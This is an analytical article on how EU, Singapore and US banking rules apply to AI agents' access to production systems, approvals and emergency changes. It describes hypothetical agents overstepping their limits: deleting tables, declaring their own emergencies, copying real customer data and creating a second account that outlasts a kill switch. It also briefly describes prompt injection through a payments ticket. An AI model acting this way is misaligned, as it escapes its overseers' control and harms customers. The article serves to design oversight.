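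The article's wide scope is a more serious problem for agents on live systems. If an agent tries to repair the payments service directly, switching off retries is a change, and so is giving another account more rights. Each change needs a documented purpose, a test, an approval and a way to reverse it. An agent that improvises twenty commands in a minute cannot complete these steps for each change. Article 17 does not address whether one approval can cover a whole class of future changes. The rollback in the patch example suggests how one might, since the change manager approved it in advance for one service and one earlier version. An approval for "whatever is needed to fix payments" would be too broad to show what the approver had assessed.

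The standard refers to independent "functions" and does not state that a person must approve. The trading standard is stricter and requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment. Under DORA, a bank could set up a reviewing agent in a separate department, give it different rights and call it an independent function. That might satisfy the wording, but if the reviewing agent used the same model as the agent it reviewed, it could easily make the same mistake. The bank's management body, usually its board, would still bear ultimate responsibility for the technology risk, and a human approver is much easier to defend for a payments release.

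The article also covers changes to the agent itself. A new model version is a software change, and BaFin describes independent review, documented tests and fallback procedures as typical for any change to an AI system. It is less clear whether the article covers an agent's standing instructions, which a manager may write in ordinary English. Adding "always fix duplicate payments immediately" could alter the agent's behaviour more than a software update would. A bank should therefore put these instructions through change management, even though the article does not mention them.

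### Emergencies

Article 17 lets banks make emergency changes before approving them. Banks must have procedures with "adequate safeguards" for these changes, and must document, assess and approve each change afterwards. If the payments service started paying every customer twice one Saturday afternoon, the bank could install a patch at once and complete these steps on Monday.

If an agent may use this exception freely, the rule could lose its effect. An agent told to keep payments running has a reason to treat any fault as urgent, and the standard does not specify who may declare an emergency. The bank should reserve that decision for a person, such as the operations engineer on call. The standard also applies least privilege to emergency access, so an urgent fault in payments does not justify giving an agent administrator rights over everything.

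Approving emergency changes afterwards also depends on someone still being able to assess them. A person might make three in a night, which a colleague can review the next morning. An agent might make three hundred, with later ones depending on earlier ones, so an approver who rejected the fifth could not simply remove it. A limit on the number of emergency changes an agent may make before a person has assessed them would keep the later approval meaningful. Even with such a limit, customers who have already received or lost money will be affected.

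### Development and test systems

The standard requires banks to separate production from development and testing, including their accounts, data and connections. An agent that has a development account and also holds a production key breaks this separation, even if it never uses the key. Banks may test in production only in identified, justified cases, for limited periods and with approval.

Non-production systems may store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form, with a narrow exception for approved tests. An agent could easily break this rule, because the quickest way to reproduce the double payments is to copy a few thousand real transactions, names included, to the development system. A developer should know from training that this is forbidden, but the bank cannot count on an agent knowing it. The bank should therefore give the agent disguised data and no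 access to the originals.

The rules for code need the least adaptation. Banks must test source code both statically (without running it) and dynamically (while running it), then draw up a plan to fix any weaknesses and monitor its progress. BaFin concludes that the same rules apply whether people or machines wrote the code. It adds that machine-written code may be harder to check because it can call AI functions the user does not know about. For example, a payments patch could send transaction details to an outside model without the bank's knowledge. Static analysis is one way to find such a call.

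These requirements also apply to departments outside IT, following a risk-based approach. BaFin notes that AI assistants let such departments build complex applications themselves. If an accountant asks an agent to write a tool for reconciling payments, the bank still has to test the tool.

Testing the agent is much harder than testing its code. The standard requires tests of whether a new system is adequate "to perform as intended". An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so passing such tests proves less than it would for the payments patch. BaFin adds that general-purpose models are harder to test than software built for one use. A bank therefore has to rely more on restricting the rights of agents with production access than on showing in advance that they behave well.

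### When the agent belongs to a vendor

Many banks will rent their agents from software companies. If a company runs a coding agent on its own servers and connects it to the bank's repository, DORA's third-party rules apply, because the law's definition of ICT services includes digital services provided on an ongoing basis. The bank remains "fully responsible" for complying with the law, even when the vendor is at fault.

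Before signing, the bank has to assess the risks, check that the vendor is suitable and consider how easily it could replace the vendor. It must enter the contract in a register that supervisors can inspect. The contract has to describe the service, state where the vendor will process data, provide for termination and oblige the vendor to help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include, among other terms, rights to inspect and audit the vendor and an exit strategy. Once an agent can release the code it drafts, the vendor can no longer argue that the agent only drafts code and therefore does not support payments.

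The staff rule in Article 20 requires unique accounts for the vendor's employees but not for the vendor's agent, even if it does the same work. The general duty to identify systems still applies. The bank can remove the doubt by requiring in the contract that each agent session have its own identity and that the vendor pass on the session's logs. The bank should also be able to cut off the agent's access without waiting for the vendor.

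The contract should also cover model updates. For critical functions, the vendor must give notice of developments that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. A new model could keep the service fast and available while behaving differently in the bank's code. Unless the service levels measure behaviour, the vendor might not think it had to report the change. BaFin advises banks to include retraining and changes to a model's structure in their risk assessment, even if the provider makes all the changes. A bank could also insist on advance notice and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

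The vendor may well buy the model from an AI company that rents computers from a cloud provider. The contract has to state whether the vendor may subcontract services that support critical functions, and the bank must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the work. BaFin expects a bank to know which parties in such a chain process its data, and where. Audit rights may be difficult to exercise against a large AI company with thousands of customers. DORA partly addresses this by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

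A bank that runs an open-source model on its own hardware avoids most of these contract problems but takes on the vendor's work. Where feasible, it must analyse and test open-source code before deployment. Reviewers can read the program that runs the model, but a source code review will not show how the model will act, because the model itself consists of billions of numbers.

### What European supervisors have said

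Supervisors have said more about AI in general than about agents' access. BaFin's guidance on access mainly covers who may use AI models and their training data. Its case study of an assistant that writes texts, emails and presentations is more relevant. In it, BaFin suggests that the assistant should retrieve only authorised data and that banks should look critically at its connections to other systems, for example by requiring the data owner's approval. But BaFin explicitly leaves aside the autonomy and adaptability of AI systems, so the guidance is more useful for the code an agent writes than for what the agent decides to do with its credentials.

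In a February 2026 speech, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, said that more than 85% of large banks used AI and that generative and agentic AI were speeding up adoption. That spring, ecbwatch, a commentator on the ECB, reported in *AI Principles* that the ECB had not published an AI guide for banks. ecbwatch also reported that officials had said privately that supervisors would eventually require a written policy covering all of a bank's AI systems.

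The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* describes a series of statements about attackers who use AI. The European supervisory authorities, which include the European Banking Authority, urged financial firms to maintain high cybersecurity standards against such attacks. The financial industry group EFR also held workshops in late 2025 and early 2026 and produced a paper on the security risks of AI agents, with examples of controls.

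The clauses on access and changes have stayed the same. EUR-Lex shows no amendment to DORA. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2025) corrected the technical standard in May 2025, but the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow reports that the correction concerned Article 22(d), on keeping evidence of incidents.

Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told the chief executives of large banks in July that DORA's requirements "remain highly relevant and valid". Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, is about attackers, who can now use AI to find and exploit software flaws much faster. Some of the measures it suggests banks consider would also suit their own agents, including least privilege, comprehensive logging and the continuous verification of users, applications and service accounts. Continuous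 verification checks an account while it is active, so it could catch an agent that runs for only twenty minutes, which a six-monthly review would miss.

The letter may also lead banks to use more agents. Buch wants banks to install more patches, faster, and to have change procedures that allow rapid fixes without destabilising their systems. Using agents to write and test patches is an obvious way to keep up. She also wants human oversight of the AI tools that banks use to find flaws and defend themselves, and Article 17 still requires independent approval of every patch. Banks had until 31 October 2026 to submit their plans, which were to cover whether they have enough staff for faster patching. The ECB intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

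## Singapore: the "never alone" rule and the guidelines on AI risk

Singapore's guidelines refer to people more explicitly than DORA's technical standard, which leaves it unclear whether software may approve a change. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, lists three principles for granting staff access in its *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021): segregation of duties, least privilege and "never alone". Under "never alone", several people carry out a sensitive task together, or one person does it and another checks it.

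The guidelines are not law, and a bank may apply them in proportion to the risk and complexity of its business. But when MAS supervises a bank, it considers how well the bank observes their "spirit". That helps in applying the access rules to AI agents, because the wording of those rules is mostly about people.

### The rules for staff

MAS's examples of sensitive tasks are initialising a system, generating PINs, creating cryptographic keys and using administrative accounts. When a bank creates a key, two officers might each enter half of it so that neither knows the whole. The principle is relevant to agents because an agent that repairs live systems will often need an administrative account.

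Segregation of duties means that different groups of employees design systems, maintain the code, run the systems, administer access and look after backups. Under least privilege, access rights depend on a person's duties and never on rank, so a head of engineering can't read the payments database just because of her position. By the same logic, her agent should not inherit her rights just because she launched it.

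Privileged users get access only when they need it, and the bank logs and reviews what they do. Anyone with access to sensitive functions must also log in with at least two factors, such as a password and a physical token. The owners of each system review access rights periodically, but MAS does not set an interval. A bank could therefore follow the guidelines by reviewing its agents' rights every week, or once a year if it could justify that.

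MAS wants each stage of testing for new code to have its own environment, open only to people who need access, and it wants test results signed off before the code reaches production. It also wants no one person to be able to develop code, compile it (turn it into a program a computer can run) and move it between environments.

### How many people an agent counts as

Suppose a bank treats releasing the payments patch as a sensitive task. Whether the release meets the "never alone" rule depends on how many people take part, and an agent can be involved in several ways.

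| Who does the work | Who checks it | People | Does it meet "never alone"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent | A colleague | Two | Yes, if the developer counts as acting through the agent |
| A developer's agent | The same developer | One | No |
| An agent that starts itself when an alarm goes off | An engineer | One | Not literally |
| A developer | A reviewing agent | One | No |
| An agent | Another agent | None, or one if the same developer launched both | No |

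In the table, "person" means a human. MAS may not have meant to rule out software as the second party, since banks had no AI agents of this kind when it wrote the guidelines in January 2021. The literal reading is still worth keeping because a dishonest developer would have to persuade a human reviewer, who can refuse or report the developer and has a job to lose. An agent has no such stake, and a developer who controls its instructions can tell it to approve. Experiments can measure how well AI reviewers catch mistakes, but a good score would not make a reviewer independent of whoever instructs it.

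An agent that starts itself is the hardest case. A bank could count the agent's named owner as the first person and the engineer as the second. But if the owner was asleep at the time, only one person has looked at the change. That may be enough for restarting a server, but the bank would do better to have two people approve a change to the payments database.

Splitting a secret also partly works with agents. If the agent holds half of a key and an officer holds the other half, the agent cannot act without her. But her half is a useful control only if she knows what the agent is about to do with the whole key.

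A bank could argue that "never alone" does not apply to AI agents, but MAS would be unlikely to accept this as observing the spirit of the guidelines. The argument is that the principle governs access for "staff", whereas an agent's account is arguably a service account, for which MAS asks only that the bank manage and monitor its use for suspicious or unauthorised activity. On this reading, an employee would need a colleague to use an administrative account, while an agent could use the same account with no one else involved.

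The rule on releasing code leaves less room for argument because it concerns what an individual can do. A developer who commands two agents, one that writes code and one that releases it, is still a single individual who can develop, compile and move code, so the rule covers him whichever accounts carry out the steps. To comply, the bank has to make sure he cannot instruct the releasing agent. The only case the wording doesn't cover is where no individual instructs the agents, for example if they pick up tickets by themselves. A bank should then apply the rule to the agents directly.

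MAS wants banks to apply the same monitoring and access restrictions to service providers with access to their systems as to their own staff. A vendor's agent therefore falls fairly clearly under the staff rules, but the bank's own agent might pass as a service account even if it does the same work. The sensible way to remove this discrepancy is to hold both to the staff rules.

### Changes, emergencies and improvised repairs

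MAS expects a change advisory board, a group of business and IT managers, to approve and prioritise changes to production. Before each change, the bank should analyse the effects on other systems, make a backup and prepare a rollback plan. As under DORA, an agent can follow these steps for the payments patch, but not for repairs it improvises on a live server.

The backup requirement is particularly useful for agents because it helps even when nobody foresaw the mistake. For an agent that can delete data, the bank should make the backup automatically and store it where the agent's credentials do not work. Otherwise the agent could delete the backup along with the original.

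MAS covers emergency changes better than the European standard, which does not specify who may declare an emergency. It wants banks to define the emergency procedure beforehand and identify who may authorise or approve such a change. If a bank names only people, an agent cannot declare its own emergency.

MAS wrote its paragraph on disaster recovery for staff restoring systems after a major failure, but it also applies well to agents. MAS warns that untested recovery measures could make an incident worse and prolong the recovery. A bank should follow its tested plan, and any departure requires a risk assessment and senior management's approval. Knight's technicians increased the firm's losses by improvising in this way when they removed the new code from seven working servers. The ability to improvise is a large part of an agent's appeal, but the guidelines leave little room for it during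 a serious failure. The agent could still be very useful in finding the cause and proposing a repair.

### AI guidelines that take effect in 2027 and 2028

MAS has since added guidelines specifically on AI. It published a draft on 13 November 2025, took comments until 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Like the 2021 guidelines, they set out supervisory expectations and are not legally binding.

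Banks do not have to meet the guidelines on AI risk yet. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027. Those on controls across an AI system's life cycle, and on the skills a bank needs to run one, start a year later. The life cycle controls are the most likely to affect what an agent may do in production, so a bank that waits for the deadline has almost two years before it must apply them. Until then, it has to work from the 2021 guidelines and their rules for staff.

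The November 2025 draft gives some idea of how MAS thinks about human oversight. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a proposed test of how much each use of AI matters, with three parts:

- Impact is what could happen if the AI failed or someone misused it.
- Complexity comes from the technology, its novelty or the data.
- Reliance depends on how far people are involved in the process or oversee it.

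An agent that drafts the payments patch for people to review and release would score lower on reliance than one that also releases it, even if both used the same model. It would also score lower on impact, because a reviewer could stop a bad patch. The OCC's framework for US examiners leads to a similar result, since it treats an agent's authority to act as a bigger source of risk than its sophistication. Both approaches give banks a reason to remove rights from an agent, which is usually easier than making the model more reliable.

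The draft also called for an inventory of every AI use case in the firm. The inventory is useful, but a single entry for "coding agent" would satisfy the requirement no matter how many copies were running, so it leaves the same gap as DORA's identity rule.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final guidelines make banks accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it. This matches DORA's position on vendors. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agentic AI would be useful.

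### Advice from the banks themselves

Banks in Singapore have written much of the practical advice, with MAS's support, and none of it is binding. The largest effort is Project MindForge, in which a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other companies produced an AI risk management toolkit that MAS released on 20 March 2026. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the toolkit contains a detailed handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and covers traditional AI, generative AI and "emerging" agentic AI. The case studies come from the participating institutions, so a bank can see how others have handled a similar system. There is also a shorter handbook for executives.

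MindForge covers risk management for AI as a whole, and an agent's access to production is a small part of that. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a MAS workgroup that is to develop risk frameworks for agentic AI, so MAS evidently sees more work to do on agents.

Four days after the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) published its *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026), whose cover is dated May 2025. Ten banks contributed, including DBS, OCBC, UOB, HSBC and JPMorgan. They drew on more than thirty uses of generative AI, which they sorted into seven categories, including coding. A bank using the handbook finds its category, looks up the risks, chooses guardrails against them and picks specific controls from an accompanying spreadsheet. For a coding assistant, the risks might include hallucination (plausible but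 wrong output), the guardrail could be monitoring and validation, and the control could be a tool that verifies the output.

This procedure is useful for the code in the payments patch but much less useful for the credentials. The working group identified 14 common risks but set aside four that lay outside its expertise in data management, including cybersecurity, data leaks and the accountability of third parties, and recommended that other ABS committees deal with them. An agent that logs in to production raises those risks. A bank that followed only the handbook could check an agent's code carefully and still let the agent log in with a shared administrator password.

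The ABS handbook addresses approval by listing inadequate human oversight as a risk, meaning that nobody is in a position to correct a failure or to validate content risky enough to require human judgement. It also lists overconfidence, which is related because an approver who trusts the model too much provides only nominal oversight.

### Checking an agent's action before it happens

A third industry document comes closest to controlling what agents do. On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial institutions and technology companies published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on agents that take actions themselves. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Fintech News Singapore's examples of these actions are initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

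Under SAFR, a bank keeps its rules for agents in a central store of controls. A check compares each action an agent proposes with those rules before it is executed. According to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the check can deny, escalate, automatically execute or observe the action, and an audit log records the decision.

Suppose the bank has an agent refund customers who paid twice because of the fault in the payments service. The rules might let it refund up to 500 Singapore dollars automatically if two payments share a reference number. A person would have to approve a refund of 50,000 dollars, and the rules would block any refund to an account other than the one that paid. The bank would also need a limit on the total amount refunded.

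This resembles the hard limits on trading algorithms, and it works for the same reason, which is that a simple program can check a refund's amount and recipient. It would work less well for an agent with administrator rights on a server, whose commands have no such fields, so SAFR is a better model for agents that move money than for agents that repair payment systems. A bank could partly address this by making the repair agent act through a release tool that accepts only a package, a destination and a time.

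Automatic execution is also hard to reconcile with "never alone", because no second person checks the individual refund. This is probably acceptable for small refunds, since staff independent of the agent's developers can set the limits beforehand. But MAS names using an administrative account as a sensitive function, and for that, a general rule written months earlier is a poor substitute for a person checking what the agent is about to do.

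SAFR has even less formal weight than the guidelines. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not predict what MAS will do next.

### Identity and approval in the national framework

Singapore also has a national framework for agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the telecoms and media regulator, published in January 2026 as advice for organisations of every kind. Unlike the 2021 guidelines, it covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too readily. IMDA argues that keeping a human in the loop has to take account of this bias, which is a bigger concern as agents become more capable. Like ASD, it recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, but it also wants organisations to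 audit regularly whether human oversight still works.

A bank can satisfy "never alone" by recording that a second person checked the change, even if she didn't read it. An audit of the kind IMDA recommends would examine how she checked it. The bank could measure how long approvers spend on each request and how often they reject one, or occasionally put a harmless but obvious fault into a test release. If approvers miss most of these faults, adding another approver is unlikely to help much, and the bank should reduce the number of requests or the agent's rights.

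LatticeFlow AI, a vendor, has turned the framework into a list of controls, two of which directly concern credentials. The first is least privilege, which the bank enforces through authentication and authorisation "rather than instructions". Telling an agent in its prompt to stay out of production is therefore no substitute for withholding the password. The second is a unique identity for each agent, much as NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo propose, but with a record of the capacity in which the agent acts, such as for a particular developer or on a standing task for the payments department.

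MAS is working on a similar problem with customers' agents. In November 2026, its chief, Chia Der Jiun, told consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts because safeguards were still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to verify an agent before it makes transactions for a customer. The protocol will also help banks establish what the agent may do and the limits of its access (CNA, 2026, *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts*).

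An agent using a developer's login creates the same problem inside the bank, but the bank can solve it more easily there because it issues the credentials and runs the systems that accept them. It can give its agents separate identities without waiting for the rest of the industry to agree on a protocol.

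## The United States: model guidance that leaves agents out, and an examiner framework that covers them

US banks have detailed rules and guidance on access to live systems, nearly all of which predate AI agents. In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators excluded agents from their new guidance on models. In November, one of them, the OCC, gave its examiners a framework that covers agents but places no new duties on banks.

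### Access rules older than agents

The binding federal text is the regulators' *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, which are part of their regulations despite the name. It briefly lists measures that a bank must consider for protecting customer information and adopt where appropriate. These include segregation of duties, background checks for employees with access to customer information, dual control (two people must act together), and access controls that admit only "authorized individuals". An agent is not an individual, but neither is a service account, and banks have used service accounts for decades. The phrase is more useful as a reminder that an individual must answer for whatever the agent accesses.

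Most of the detail is in the manuals of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US regulators coordinate their examinations. Its 2016 booklet on information security covers least privilege, segregation of duties, regular reviews of access rights and tighter control of privileged accounts. Its 2024 booklet on development, acquisition and maintenance covers changes from request to release. An examiner who applied both to the payments patch would look for separate development, test and production systems, a record of who approved the release and a tested way to reverse it. She would also ask whether the developer could move his own code into production, and the bank ought to answer that question for the developer and his agents together. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), published in June, still has an appendix on key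 examination booklets, alongside a list of cybersecurity guidance going back to 2014.

The FFIEC's 2021 guidance on authentication counts service accounts, applications and devices as users, along with employees, board members and third parties, whereas DORA does not define "user". Under the FFIEC guidance, an agent that logs in to a bank's systems is fairly clearly a user in its own right, whoever launched it.

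New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, is binding and much more specific. It applies to firms with a licence or charter under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, including the New York branches of many foreign banks. It generally does not cover national banks, which the OCC charters.

New York's regulation defines a privileged account as any "authorized user account or service account" that can perform security-relevant functions closed to ordinary users, such as adding accounts or changing a system's configuration. An agent's account is therefore privileged if it can change the configuration of the payments servers, whether the bank calls it a user account or a service account. Under Singapore's guidelines, by contrast, a bank could argue that an agent has only a service account and so is exempt from the rules for privileged staff.

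A firm must limit how many privileged accounts it has, what they can do and when anyone uses them. At least once a year it must review all access rights and remove those that nobody needs. Larger firms must also monitor privileged activity and run a privileged access management system. Such a system typically stores the passwords to privileged accounts, hands them out for one session and records what happens in it, so it is well suited to issuing just-in-time credentials to agents.

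Some of the wording still fits people better than AI agents. Access must not exceed what is "necessary to perform the user's job", but an AI agent is assigned tasks rather than a job. The limit works if the bank treats the current ticket as the job, but it is worthless if the job includes anything the bank might ask a coding agent to do this year. The definition of an authorized user does mention an "agent", but in the old legal sense of a person who acts for somebody else.

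The rule on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, applies to any "individual" who accesses the firm's systems, so it seems to leave agents out. A lighter version for very small firms covers privileged accounts but exempts service accounts that prohibit interactive login, in which someone opens a session and types commands. A conventional release tool doesn't need such a session, but an agent with a command line works much as a person does. Few banks are small enough to use the lighter version, but any bank would do well to adopt its distinction and apply administrator controls to service accounts that an agent can use interactively.

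Every year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must certify that the firm complied or acknowledge that it did not. Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate, so certification alone does not show that controls work. Before a bank certifies its access controls, it should try to make an agent exceed its rights.

### Spring 2026: agents fall outside the model guidance

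In February, the US Treasury released a voluntary AI risk management framework for financial firms. It contains 230 control objectives, and firms apply more of them as they get further in adopting AI. This approach suits a firm's overall AI policy better than it suits access control. A bank with one agent has hardly begun to adopt AI, but if that agent has an administrator account on the payments servers, the bank needs strict controls on it from the first day.

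On 17 April, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, replaced their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. A model is traditionally a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger that the estimate is wrong or that staff misuse it. The previous guidance, from 2011, called for people with no stake in a model to check it before the bank relied on it and to keep checking it afterwards.

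The OCC (2026) presented the update as part of its effort to reduce "unnecessary burden". The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) also withdrew the model risk booklet in its handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the regulators narrowed the definition of "model" and explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI.

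This exclusion matters less than it might seem for production credentials, because banks never relied on model guidance to decide who may log in to the payments database. An agent can delete a table without producing an estimate, and the access rules apply to its account whether or not the agent counts as a model.

But the old guidance had taught banks habits that would work well for agents, such as keeping a list of every model and having someone independent check each one. American Banker's commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that SR 26-2 leaves open who governs what comes next. The task falls to every existing department, from procurement to internal audit, and all of them have to revise assumptions they made before machines acted without being asked. The commentary challenges bankers to name the person responsible for each agent in their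 critical processes without making a phone call first. A bank could do this if it has recorded an owner for every agent account, but a bank that lets agents run under developers' logins might not even know how many agents it has.

The regulators also planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic models. The OCC's risk report in May mentioned the plan, and Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took it as a sign that guidance would follow. The law firm Orrick (2026) was more cautious, saying that the answers may inform future supervisory expectations. In the meantime, banks had to infer regulators' views on agents from examiners' questions.

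### What examiners and the states did in the meantime

By June, federal examiners were raising AI in every routine examination, and in October they were asking whether banks could control autonomous systems. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026), a Reuters report, describes questions about how banks use, limit and monitor advanced models.

A bank can answer the first of these questions with a list of projects. The question about limits is harder because an honest answer has to come from the access settings. If the bank says its coding agent may not access production, the examiner can ask to see the agent's account.

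State regulators went further than federal ones. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the playbook covers generative AI, which the federal model guidance leaves out. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, so it could face detailed questions about AI from its state examiner but have no matching federal text to help it prepare for its federal examiner.

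Later that month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal agencies had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance". The attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

### The OCC's framework of 4 November

The OCC published its examiner framework as Bulletin 2026-54. The framework takes the term "super intelligence" (SI) from a presidential order of September 2026 and reflects that order's support for adopting the technology. The OCC used SI to help prepare the document and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic SI because the April guidance still covers other models.

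The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column applies each pillar to the agent that writes and releases the payments patch.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might look at |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which systems the agent may open and what it may do there |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What a bad release would do to customers |
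| Control | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; management of data and of model risk; a human in or on the loop | The agent's credentials, and who approves the release |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency; again a human in or on the loop | Who owns the agent and who gets the alerts |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How quickly staff can cut the agent off and restore the service |
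| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the limits hold when someone tests them |

The purpose component is the most relevant to access. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what an agent should and should not do, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change, which would presumably include a vendor replacing the model.

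The document may also record "who or what" is allowed to invoke the agent. This helps with a problem that DORA's technical standard leaves to the bank, which is that a developer could launch one agent to write code and another to release it. If the release agent's entry allows only the release engineer to invoke it, neither the developer nor his coding agent is permitted to do so. The bank still has to configure the release agent to refuse them.

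Documenting an agent's limits does not enforce them. A bank could write that the agent works only in the code repository and then give it a key that also gives access to the payments database. An examiner can catch this by comparing the document with the rights on the agent's account, which takes a few minutes if the agent has its own account and may be impossible if it uses a developer's.

The cybersecurity component gives a second reason to compare them. It suggests that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in or do damage. If an attacker takes over the agent through instructions hidden in the payments ticket, the attacker can do whatever the agent can do. An unused permission is harmless while the agent works as intended, but an attacker may well use it. A bank that treats permissions this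 way would remove the unused ones even from an agent that had never made a mistake.

In the framework, a human on the loop has both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. Much of what is called monitoring doesn't meet this standard. For example, an engineer who gets an alert after the agent has deleted a table has the authority to intervene but not the practical ability. The degree of human involvement may also depend on how many actions the agent takes, so an examiner could reasonably ask the change manager how many releases he approved last night and how long he spent on each.

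Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. If an agent closes 9,999 tickets correctly and deletes the payments table on the next, its average performance is still high. The data governance component also covers prompts, outputs and logs, which an investigator would need to find out why the agent deleted the table.

Under governance, a bank may keep a complete inventory, name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and give someone authority to approve at "meaningful" points in an agent's lifecycle. This nearly answers the complaint in American Banker, although "may" is weaker than the wording sought in the commentary. For more autonomous or consequential uses, the bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent and recover. Testing the plan matters as much as having one, because a kill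 switch that revokes the agent's password does little if the agent has already created a second account. The bank also needs a fallback. If agents have handled every release for two years, it should make sure some engineers can still do one by hand.

The same component mentions outside agents that interact through a bank's channels, such as a customer's own. A customer may give an AI agent her banking password and ask it to pay her bills, and the login looks like hers to the bank. Banks had the same problem with budgeting apps that logged in as the customer to copy account data. The better solution was to give each app its own token, which opens only part of the account and can be cancelled by the customer. MAS's planned protocol for identifying customers' agents would serve a similar purpose. The bank's rules for service accounts don't help when the bank never issued the agent a credential,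 but it can still limit what any customer login may do, such as how much it can send to a new payee in a day.

### Ranking agents by consequence

Under the OCC's framework, a bank may rank its agents by the consequences of failure, the level of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank lets the system act in a person's place), rather than by technical sophistication. It includes an example method for sorting agents into risk tiers, but banks may use another.

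Morrison Foerster lists the factors a bank could weigh. Most concern the use itself, such as whether anyone can reverse a decision, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how autonomously the system works. Another factor, "permission scope", concerns the credentials and can change the result completely, as four versions of an agent in the payments example show. The ranking applies these factors and is not the OCC's own.

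| Agent | What its credentials allow | Can the bank undo the worst mistake? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes release notes, with its own account | Reading the ticket and the code | Yes, by correcting the notes | Low |
| Writes the patch, with its own account | Editing a working copy | Yes, if review or testing catches it | Medium |
| Writes release notes, under the release engineer's login | Starting a release while her access is open | Only in part, since wrong payments may already have gone out | High |
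| Repairs live servers, with an administrator account | Changing settings and deleting data | Perhaps, from a backup that the agent cannot reach | Highest |

The two agents that write release notes have the same purpose and could use the same model. A bank that ranked them by purpose would put both at the bottom and apply its lightest controls to an agent that can start a release. Ranking agents by what their credentials allow avoids this. It also lets the bank lower an agent's rank easily, by giving the agent its own account with fewer rights.

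Ranking by consequence also requires the bank to foresee the consequences, a problem that better credentials don't fix. Knight's staff presumably would not have ranked an unused feature from 2003 as their most dangerous code. Foreseeing the consequences is harder when an agent finds its own route to a goal, because the worst outcome may depend on a combination of rights that looks harmless. The framework lists interdependencies as a factor, and a bank should take them seriously for any agent that can call other agents.

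### How much weight the framework has

The OCC deliberately limited the framework's force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Examiners should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. Banks may, but need not, define a separate SI risk appetite, which is the amount of such risk the board is willing to accept.

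Banks will probably follow it anyway. Schroeder notes that they typically comply closely with guidance of this kind, and a bank that knows which sixteen subjects an examiner may raise has good reason to prepare for them. The effect on access could be considerable, because a technology department that has wanted for years to clean up its service accounts can now tell the board that OCC examiners may ask about agents' permissions.

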